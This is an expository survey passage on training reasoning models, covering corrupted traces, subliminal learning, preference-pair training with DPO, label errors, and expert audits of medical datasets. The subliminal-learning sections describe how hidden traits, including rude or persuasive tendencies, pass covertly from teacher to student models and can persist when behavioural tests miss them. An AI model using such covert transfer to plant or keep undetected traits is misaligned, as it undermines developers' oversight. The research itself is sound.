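In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), models trained on reasoning traces swapped in from unrelated mazes solved more mazes than models trained on correct traces. The traces were logs of a standard search algorithm, which list every square the algorithm considers on its way to a path. On one type of maze, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of the test mazes, one trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%. On another type, the scores were 56.2% with correct logs and 89.1% with swapped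 ones. The models trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log.

This is hard to explain if the model learns to search by imitating the log. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning. As they swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. A log also gives the model many more tokens to write before it must commit to a path, and the model may be able to use them for computation unrelated to their meaning.

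The results of the two studies conflict on whether irrelevant traces help, so the effect probably depends on the task. In both studies, every training example ended in the correct answer, which was not guaranteed in most of the planted-error experiments.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results does not reliably fix faulty steps. In the maze study, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1% on the second type of maze, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, accuracy also rose, and nearly all logs stayed valid.

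Students also take over habits that are not errors. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question needed it. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces contained no unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on the shortest possible traces. A model may therefore write concise solutions only because its training examples were concise.

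Traces that help a student may also be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students to answer questions using several kinds of trace and had 100 people rate how easy the traces were to understand. Long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the best students but got the lowest ratings. Incorrect traces did not always lower the students' accuracy.

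### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data that shows no sign of it. A careful reader could find a false step or a leaked phrase in the data, but not a trait passed on this way. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student that has never seen the instruction trains on the remaining outputs. Asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before training. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote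 computer code or reasoning traces.

The trait usually passes only if teacher and student start from the same base model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. A simplified version treats the imitation loss as a squared difference between outputs. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters, and that training on some trait has moved the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. On any piece of text, let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training to reduce this difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

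$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only small steps and teachers that acquired their trait through training. It also doesn't establish how strongly a trait will pass, which can range from unnoticeable to obvious.

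In work on reasoning data, the teacher and student often share a base model, which is the condition for subliminal learning. In *STaR* and *Self-Verified Distillation*, they are the same model. In the medical audit, they came from different companies, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the student's false steps.

### The dispute over the fine-tuning method

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what subliminal learning is. Both concern *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

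$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappears with full fine-tuning. When they trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, and without that prompt its rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning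 is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested three models and also found that preferences passed to the student only under low-rank training. But they also explain the effect. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and this shift slightly changes which numbers it writes. The easiest way for the student to match those numbers is to learn a similar shift, which also changes how it talks about animals.

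Their main evidence comes from removing the shift. When they cancelled it while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the learned shift in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared. The shift also explains why teacher and student must share a base model, since another model represents the same preference by a different direction. It also predicts which traits will pass to students. When adding the shift for an animal directly had no effect on the model's preferences, students did not acquire a preference for that animal from numbers either.

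The papers therefore agree on most of the facts. Nief and colleagues even found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA weights was enough to produce most of the effect. The papers differ on whether a mechanism that appears only under certain training settings should be called an artifact. This disagreement has limited importance for developers because LoRA is common. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used it to train all of their student models for medicine. It is also unclear how far the result extends, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its public service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method that service uses.

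### How a trait fades over generations

When one student's outputs train the next, a trait could build up or die out. Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They first trained a Qwen model to name the owl in all of its answers about animals. That model then generated number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy generated the numbers used to train the next.

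The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, it fell by about a tenth of its value per generation on average, reaching 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of the starting models because their outputs contained many usable number sequences. Teachers that wrote few usable sequences gave their students little to learn from, so the effect might fade faster in a typical chain.

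A trait can also persist when a behavioural test does not detect it. With the default system prompt removed, owls appeared in none of the tenth-generation students' 180 answers, but the students' internal activity was still shifted towards that of the teachers with the owl preference. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model, again without the system prompt, owls appeared in 18.9% of its answers.

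### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A student can even acquire a trait from a model whose writing it never sees. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables in groups of eight attempts. A judge scored each attempt, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal, such as the elephant. For comparison, a second copy of the student trained with a judge that preferred another, such as the tiger.

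To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference for elephants over tigers in proportion to

$$\sum_c A(c)\,k(c).$$

Here $A(c)$ is the judge's score for attempt $c$ relative to the other attempts in its group, and $k(c)$ measures how closely learning to write $c$ is tied to preferring elephants. A judge's preference for an animal had a slight effect on whether it favoured larger or smaller numbers. If the lists a judge favours also tend to have a positive $k$, the student gradually comes to prefer elephants, even though it is learning only which numbers to write.

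Kim and Choi ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two because the students' lists failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved towards its judge's animal, by a standard that allows about 5% of such findings to be false positives. When they removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared.

The effects were small. They typically changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several versions the students' choices of animal hardly changed. The scores were also unusually informative, because each was the exact log probability that the judge gave to the student's text. A mark out of ten would convey less detail.

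With the same method, judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed some of these less harmless traits on to the students' answers. The researchers detected no transfer of animal preferences with judges from the other model family. Those judges' scores also reflected their preference and changed what the student wrote, but the judges favoured different lists, which did not move the student towards their animal.

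## Correcting errors with preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to copy a trace, including its false steps. A preference pair also includes a trace to avoid. In the medical audit, for example, the distilled student made a mistake about urine that the original student did not. A labeller who noticed the mistake could mark the original student's trace as better, and training on many such pairs might correct some of the errors that distillation introduced.

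### How developers build pairs

To build preference pairs, developers usually sample several completions from the model they are training. For the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored the completions, and the developers paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest. They dropped a pair if one output was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a certain length. They prompted GPT-OSS-120B to rely mainly on the final answer, so these labels contain little information about the reasoning steps.

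*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used a similar method, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and four completions per prompt. Its developers lacked the resources to collect human labels. In mathematics, an answer checker can replace the judge, and the developer pairs a solution that passes with one that fails. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) used substitute labels for mathematics and code because human-verified labels were scarce, and found improvements in both.

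Experts can label pairs too, if the developer limits how many they have to read. *MentalHospital* (2026) trains a model to evaluate psychiatric consultations. A clinician saw only the cases on which the model had low confidence and picked the best of five candidate ratings, each with a rationale.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 17 open models to generate responses, taking half of those for each instruction from the student's own starting model. Mixing that model's responses with those of other models worked best. Choosing pairs in which both responses scored at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 also helped, as did choosing pairs whose scores differed by only 2 or 3 points.

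A teacher model can also write both responses in a preference pair. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a strong teacher model diagnose a small student model's mistakes in legal questions and turn each into a general instruction, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period. The teacher used the instruction to write a flawed argument, then wrote a corrected one. The researchers kept only pairs that confused the student, measured by how much more confident it was in the flawed argument than in the corrected one.

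### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a question $x$, a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an output under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model made before this training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an output has become. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes, and the function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

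The scaled margin, $m$, is everything inside $\sigma$. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred output by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15, then $m$ is $0.1\times(5+15)=2$ and the loss falls to 0.13. The gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$ (*The Reasoning Trap*, 2025), so it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12 of its maximum as the model learns to separate the two outputs.

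The label applies to the whole output. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because its developers wanted both the reasoning and the final decision to resemble an expert's. But training also makes the true steps in a rejected trace less likely, along with the false one. The problem is smaller if both traces begin with the same steps $p$ and then continue differently, as $c^+$ and $c^-$. The probability of $p$ cancels, because

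$$\log\pi_\theta(p\,c^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(p\,c^-\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(c^+\mid x,p)-\log\pi_\theta(c^-\mid x,p).$$

A pair that splits at the first error therefore trains the model only on what follows the split.

Because the loss depends on a difference, it can fall even while the preferred output becomes less likely. If its log probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's drops by 25, $m$ is again 2, but the preferred output is now less than 1% as likely as before. Other outputs, which nobody has compared, have become more likely instead. A variant used for reasoning counters this with a likelihood term:

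$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\lambda}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred output and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. This term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss per token, so it also trains the model to copy any false steps in the preferred trace. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a project, SFR-Judges, that trained judges with a combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

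### What wrong labels do

Suppose a labeller mixes up the better and worse outputs at random with probability $\eta$. For pairs of a given kind, the expected loss is

$$-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(m)-\eta\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-(1-\eta)$, which is zero when

$$m=\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With no wrong labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The margin that minimizes the loss is about 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.85 when 30% are wrong, and zero when 50% are wrong. Random errors therefore weaken a preference but don't reverse it, as long as most labels are right. A margin of 2.2 is substantial, since at a $\beta$ of 0.1 it corresponds to a change of 22 in the difference between the two log probabilities.

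A judge that is consistently wrong about one kind of error does more harm than one that makes the same number of mistakes spread evenly across kinds. Suppose 1,000 pairs are divided equally among ten kinds of error, and 100 of them are labeled wrongly. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, the best margin is 2.2 for every kind. If they all concern one kind, such as double counting that happens to give the right answer, the student learns to avoid the other nine kinds and to prefer that one. The labels are 90% accurate in both cases. The second case is a realistic risk because judges tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves.

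This calculation assumes the student learns one margin for all similar pairs. A student that memorises individual pairs can also learn the wrong labels.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested the effect of random errors by swapping the labels on a share of the preference pairs. Fu and Xue trained a student model, Llama-3.2-3B, for three rounds on everyday conversations. After each round, the student wrote new responses, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) ranked them, and the researchers again swapped the same share of labels. The table shows how often a GPT judge preferred the student's responses to those it gave before preference training.

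| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The results broadly fit the formula. With half of the labels swapped, the student hardly changed, and with 70% swapped it got worse. The formula for a single round doesn't explain why the students with 10% and 30% of labels swapped declined in the third round.

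Fu and Xue also tried using a weighted average of earlier models as the reference. This raised the third-round result from 59.7% to 68.4% with 10% of labels swapped, and from 63.9% to 70.8% with none swapped. Much of the benefit is therefore unrelated to label errors.

### False positives and repeated sampling

An answer checker errs systematically by accepting unsound solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions to a question are sound, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the unsound ones. Then 14.5% of all solutions pass and 4.5% are unsound but pass, so 31% of the passing solutions are unsound.

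Sampling more solutions to the same question doesn't change this share if the developer picks a passing solution at random. It does change which questions enter the training set, because a question can supply a pair only if at least one solution passes and at least one fails. The table shows how often three kinds of question meet this condition when the checker still accepts 5% of wrong solutions.

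| Chance that a solution is correct | Passed solutions that are wrong | Usable pair from 2 samples | Usable pair from 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 47% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 25% | 92% |
| 1% | 83% | 11% | 63% |

If the questions are divided equally among the three kinds and each usable question supplies one pair, 22% of the preferred solutions are wrong with two samples per question and 33% with 16. Most of the questions that become usable with the extra samples are hard, and a pass on a hard question is more likely to be a false positive.

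In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. If a model first passes a question on its $N$th sample, the observed pass rate is $1/N$. A larger $N$ therefore suggests that the model is less able to solve the question, and the expected share of false positives rises. The proof assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rate on every question, but in practice the answers to some questions are much easier to guess.

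They tested the prediction on solutions by Qwen3-8B that an answer checker had passed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics examined 100 solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged larger samples from the same groups.

| Samples needed to get both a pass and a fail | Wrong according to mathematicians | Wrong according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
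|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, though each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The model judges showed the same trend but flagged at most about half as many solutions as the mathematicians did. Only one mathematician read each solution, so some of the difference could come from how strictly people and models treated gaps in an argument. Both judges are now old models, and stronger ones would probably catch more.

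### Correcting a failed attempt

Rao and colleagues propose sampling only two solutions. If both fail, the student receives one of them along with the correct answer and writes a corrected solution. The method then removes the final answer from the correction and checks whether the student can reach that answer again from the remaining steps. If it can, the correction becomes the preferred output and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

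The table compares this with ordinary sampling after four rounds of DPO. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Pairs from | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 samples | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| 2 samples and corrections | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

More sampling lowered Llama's score by a point and raised Qwen3-4B's by about as much, so the extra false positives did not reliably make the student models worse. When the researchers gave Llama exactly 5,000 pairs regardless of the number of samples, its score stayed between 21.3 and 21.4. The advantage of corrections over two samples was also within about a point on every model. The clearest benefit of corrections over 16 samples is that they took about a fifth of the processing time per question on Llama and Qwen3-4B.

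The contrast between the rejected and corrected solutions seems to matter more than the corrected text. When the student was given the correct answer but not its failed attempt, Llama's score fell from 22.2 to 18.0. When the researchers trained Llama only to imitate the corrected solutions, without rejected outputs, it scored 11.0, well below the untrained model.

The results changed when the researchers replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and again trained Llama for four rounds. With 16 samples, the student found a solution ending in the false "0" for 28.1% of the samples they counted, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet the student trained with two samples did worse. Its score fell from 20.0 in the first round to 12.7 in the fourth, while the student trained with 16 ended at 19.1. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of useful pairs. With corrections, the score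 rose from 18.3 to 20.4.

### Results from other kinds of pairs

Preference training can also compare explanations that lead to the same answer. *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for two models that answer questions about images. The researchers taught each model to give a reason before its answer, then sampled up to six distinct responses per question. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4o's scores, was given the reference answer and compared every pair of responses in both orders. The researchers combined the judge's scores with the answering model's confidence to choose the best and worst responses, trained the model on these with DPO, and repeated the process.

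On MMStar, a broad test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 34.7 to 38.9 in three rounds, and LLaVA-Next-8B rose from 42.6 to 47.6 in two. LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on the same data without reasons scored only 33.7. The benchmark scores only answers, so these gains don't show that the explanations became more accurate. That would need a separate check, because in the medical audit answers improved while steps got worse.

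The choice of dataset also matters. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained the same two models on five public preference datasets with identical settings.

| Preference data | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 12.1 | 71.3 | 36.2 |
| TuluDPO | 79.5 | 22.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| ORPO | 82.0 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 41.9 |
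| UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 18.8 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| HelpSteer | 76.9 | 14.9 | 71.9 | 37.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 15.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 |

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled HelpSteer, but the table doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better. HelpSteer is also smaller, and a judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. The two datasets that helped most with mathematics, TuluDPO and ORPO, also contain many mathematics problems.

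Djuhera and colleagues then scored every pair with a separate reward model. In all the datasets except the one for code, its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. Some of the mismatches must be errors by the reward model, and others involve outputs of nearly equal quality, so probably fewer than 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

He and colleagues found that, as with step labels, a labeller's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness in training. They kept the instructions and responses fixed and changed only how a model scored them, to isolate the labeller's effect. Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, produced better training labels than a specialised reward model, by 1.4 points on average, although the reward model was far more accurate on a standard test of judges (94.3% against 84.0%).

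They also compared six scoring prompts. The simplest asked for a score for one response at a time and led to an average of 43.5 across five benchmarks. The most elaborate asked for a comparison of two responses, with detailed guidelines and explanations, and led to 40.3. Most of this gap came from tests of conversation. The six results on Eurus, a set of tests in mathematics, code and reasoning, ranged only from 57.6 to 58.3, so the prompt seems to matter little for reasoning.

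### Choices made while grading

Experts sometimes compare outputs as part of their ordinary work. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected such choices in a university probability course. For each piece of homework, teaching assistants saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They could choose one, edit it or write their own, and the comment they settled on became the preferred output. They did not choose between grades. Each assignment produced about 1,400 training examples on average, which the researchers used to train the Llama model before the next assignment.

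Ten current and former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained Llama's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. They also rated Llama's comments as more insightful, with an average of 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o's. A version of Llama trained only on old comments, without preferences, scored 2.82.

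A small model can therefore learn what a group of teachers values from a modest number of choices. Llama learned from the preferences how to respond to students' mistakes, but it did not have to find them, because GPT-4o did that first and passed its observations on.

### Expert labels against judge labels

A direct test would have specialists and a model judge label the same pairs of solutions, train one student on each set of labels, and check the students' reasoning steps. Wang, Zeng and colleagues wrote in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that they knew of no evidence on how well models give preference feedback compared with specialists. For summaries and dialogue, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that training on models' labels worked as well as training on people's. An early comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), obtained its model labels from the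 probabilities a model assigned to "1" and "2" when asked which of two outputs was better. These results may not extend to reasoning, because summaries and dialogue don't have long chains of steps in which an error can go unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues' results are indirect evidence. They collected about 40,000 comparisons, including 4,918 in science and mathematics from people with relevant degrees. They trained reward models on these and on earlier datasets, all starting from Llama-3.3-70B, and tested whether the models could tell right solutions from wrong ones. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a reward model trained on the general, science and code comparisons was 84.5% accurate. Reward models trained on two earlier datasets that included labels from language models were 72.1% and 69.3% accurate.

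The datasets differ in their questions and responses as well as their labels, so expertise may not explain the gap. The science comparisons alone gave 79.9%. The general comparisons, whose annotators needed no special degree, gave 79.8%, though there were almost four times as many. Comparisons from people chosen for their fluency in other languages gave 82.4%.

Experts' labels also depend on the instructions they are given. Wang and colleagues told software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the engineers' comparisons picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on the JudgeBench test, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on style explains the low accuracy.

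In Rao and colleagues' experiment, the mathematicians rejected far more solutions than the two judges did. If the mathematicians were right, a developer who used one of those judges to filter the preferred solutions would have left in many of the wrong ones. The experiment didn't measure how much removing them would help a student.

### Whether repeated rounds amplify errors

Repeated rounds of DPO can strengthen both correct and mistaken preferences. Developers often make the trained model the reference for the next round, which resets the margin to zero. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, each round can add 2.2 to the scaled margin, or 6.6 over three rounds. If the judge mislabels a certain kind of pair 70% of the time, the margin for those pairs moves 0.85 in the wrong direction each round, or about 2.5 over three.

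In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or a low opinion of humanity, and used its outputs to train the next model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength in each generation.

With supervised fine-tuning, each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model, and the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in training. In one setting, optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost vanished by the sixth generation when it had trained on 26. When the models wrote and trained on documents instead of conversations, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model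 ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

When each round of DPO continued from the previous round's model, optimism and a mystical, emotional tone grew over several rounds, in some runs to an extreme. The preferred outputs in these runs came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large training set, and growth there stopped after the second round.

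Every label in this experiment favoured the model with the trait, so the calculation above predicts that the trait would grow. A labeller who disliked the trait would have pushed the model away from it. Roe and colleagues studied personas and beliefs rather than false reasoning steps. Checking answers between rounds would remove many false steps but not a tone of voice.

The reasoning experiments had mixed results over repeated rounds. Without corrupted answers, Rao and colleagues' Llama student fell from 21.5 in the first round to 20.7 in the fourth when it took 16 samples per question, but rose from 19.8 to 22.2 when it used corrections. Wu and colleagues' models improved for two or three rounds. If nobody has checked the labels for consistent mistakes, restarting from the original model each time is a sensible precaution, though it gives up some of the gains from useful preferences.

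### What preference pairs can fix

Preference pairs work best on errors that the student model can already avoid some of the time. If it produces a sound solution 10% of the time, eight samples will include at least one with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. If it produces one only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is below 1%, and any solution that passes an imperfect checker is probably wrong. Pairs are well suited to correcting the medical student model's confusion about urine, because the same model had been right before distillation. They are less suited to correcting an error about a drug interaction that the model has never learned.

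A teacher model can write the missing solution, but the result then depends on the teacher's accuracy. In Li and colleagues' legal experiment, GPT-4o was only 67% accurate on a task about privacy policies. Students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached 59% and 60% when GPT-4o wrote their preference pairs, and 81% and 85% when a Qwen teacher that was 83% accurate wrote them. A student can still outscore its teacher. On a set of contract questions, the larger student scored 97%, while GPT-4o, its teacher, scored 92%. The students also had supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so DPO accounts for only part of the change.

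Preferences can train a student model to say when it lacks knowledge, even if the teacher lacks that knowledge too. *The Reasoning Trap* studies models that invent software tools. Its preferred output is an honest refusal when the required tool is missing and correct use of the tool when it is available. The same approach could discourage a student model from inventing medical mechanisms, but someone has to recognise the invention first. If the judge accepts the invention as fact, the confident false explanation may become the preferred output.

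## Studies of expert review and small expert samples

A specialist may notice that a medical mechanism is invented even when every model judge accepts it, but specialists have time to read only a small part of a training set. Developers can ask them to correct individual items, improve the instructions that annotator models follow, or label a small sample so that developers can estimate how many errors the whole set contains.

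### An audit of a medical dataset

MedCalc-Bench is a public dataset of about 11,000 questions. Each asks for a medical score, such as a patient's risk of stroke, and includes a written description of the patient. To produce the reference answers, GPT-3.5 matched patients with scores, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and a script did the calculation.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each reference answer five times. The researchers flagged 279 answers (27%) as likely wrong because at least four of the five checks found a clinically meaningful error. In one, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script had counted part of a coma score twice. A third item asked for a correction that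 applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. A physician read seven of the flagged items and agreed with the criticism in all seven.

Gemini then recalculated every answer without seeing the original. Its five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 items. For 286 of these, the new answer either differed from the original by more than 5% or was that the score could not be calculated from the description. These items again make up 27% of the test set, but both checks used the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

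Three physicians calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed items without seeing the original or recalculated answers. Their scores matched the recalculated answers on 37 items (74%) and the original answers on 10 (20%). Only one physician worked on each item. Neither percentage applies to the whole dataset, because the researchers chose these items for their large disagreements. The recalculated answers differed from the physicians' on 13 of the 50 items, so a developer who replaced the original answers with them would still have had many errors among the hardest items.

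### Training on the corrected labels

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of the corrections by training two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 4,593 items from the training set. With all else the same, one copy earned rewards for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's recalculated ones.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|
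| 50 items with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 items with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies of the model had scored 28% on the physicians' items before training, so training on even the faulty answers raised the score. The recalculated answers added 13.5 points on those items and 8.7 points on the larger test, but only about 1 point on three related medical tests.

The largest gain, 13.5 points, amounts to about seven questions and comes from the items on which the two sets of answers disagree most. The 887-item test favours the second copy, because Gemini supplied both that copy's training answers and the test answers. The researchers trained only one copy on each set, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between runs. Still, all the differences are in the same direction, and they fit the earlier finding that wrong reference answers damage reinforcement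 learning.

The physicians' 50 answers gave the researchers a reason to prefer one automatic labelling method over another. That method then labelled the thousands of training items, which no physician read.

### Reviewing samples until they pass

Experts reviewed a larger share of the data in *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 7,079 patient histories. GPT-4o had divided each history into stages of treatment and added an initial treatment plan. Three medical students checked the output first. Two clinicians then read a random 30% of the cases, returned the faulty ones for correction, and repeated the review until the accuracy in their sample reached 95%.

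A sample's accuracy says something about the unread cases only if the clinicians draw new cases in each round. If they reread the cases they had sent back, the sample will improve while the rest stays as it was. The stopping rule also rewards luck, which matters when samples are small. Suppose 90% of cases are sound and a reviewer reads 40 of them. At least 38 will be sound with probability

$$0.9^{40}+40(0.1)(0.9^{39})+780(0.1^2)(0.9^{38})\approx 22\%.$$

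The chance of passing at least once in four rounds with new samples is 64%, even if nobody corrects anything. With samples as large as 30% of ClinicalMC, luck would have little effect on the result.

Hou and colleagues then had three senior clinicians, who had taken no part in the earlier review, judge 4,000 cases on six yes-or-no criteria. They report that 93.3% of cases passed. But they also say that a case had to meet all six criteria and that only 91.9% met the hardest one, so the two figures can't both be right. The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 93.3%. The team corrected the cases that failed. If the other 3,079 cases were faulty at the published rate of 6.7%, about 200 of those remained in the dataset.

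### Models that check experts

Experts make mistakes too, and models can help find them. Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers, employs people with doctorates to write and solve hard problems. In an account of its own methods, the company describes using a debate between models to check these experts' answers. Two models solve a problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the expert, they debate the answer, and a third model gives the verdict.

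On a private set of more than 500 problems, half of which had wrong answers, the debate detected 82% of these, while a single model detected 23%. The models were small open-weight ones from 2025, so current models would probably need less help. Scale also found that the share of correct answers wrongly flagged rose with debate by an average of 29 percentage points across its tests.

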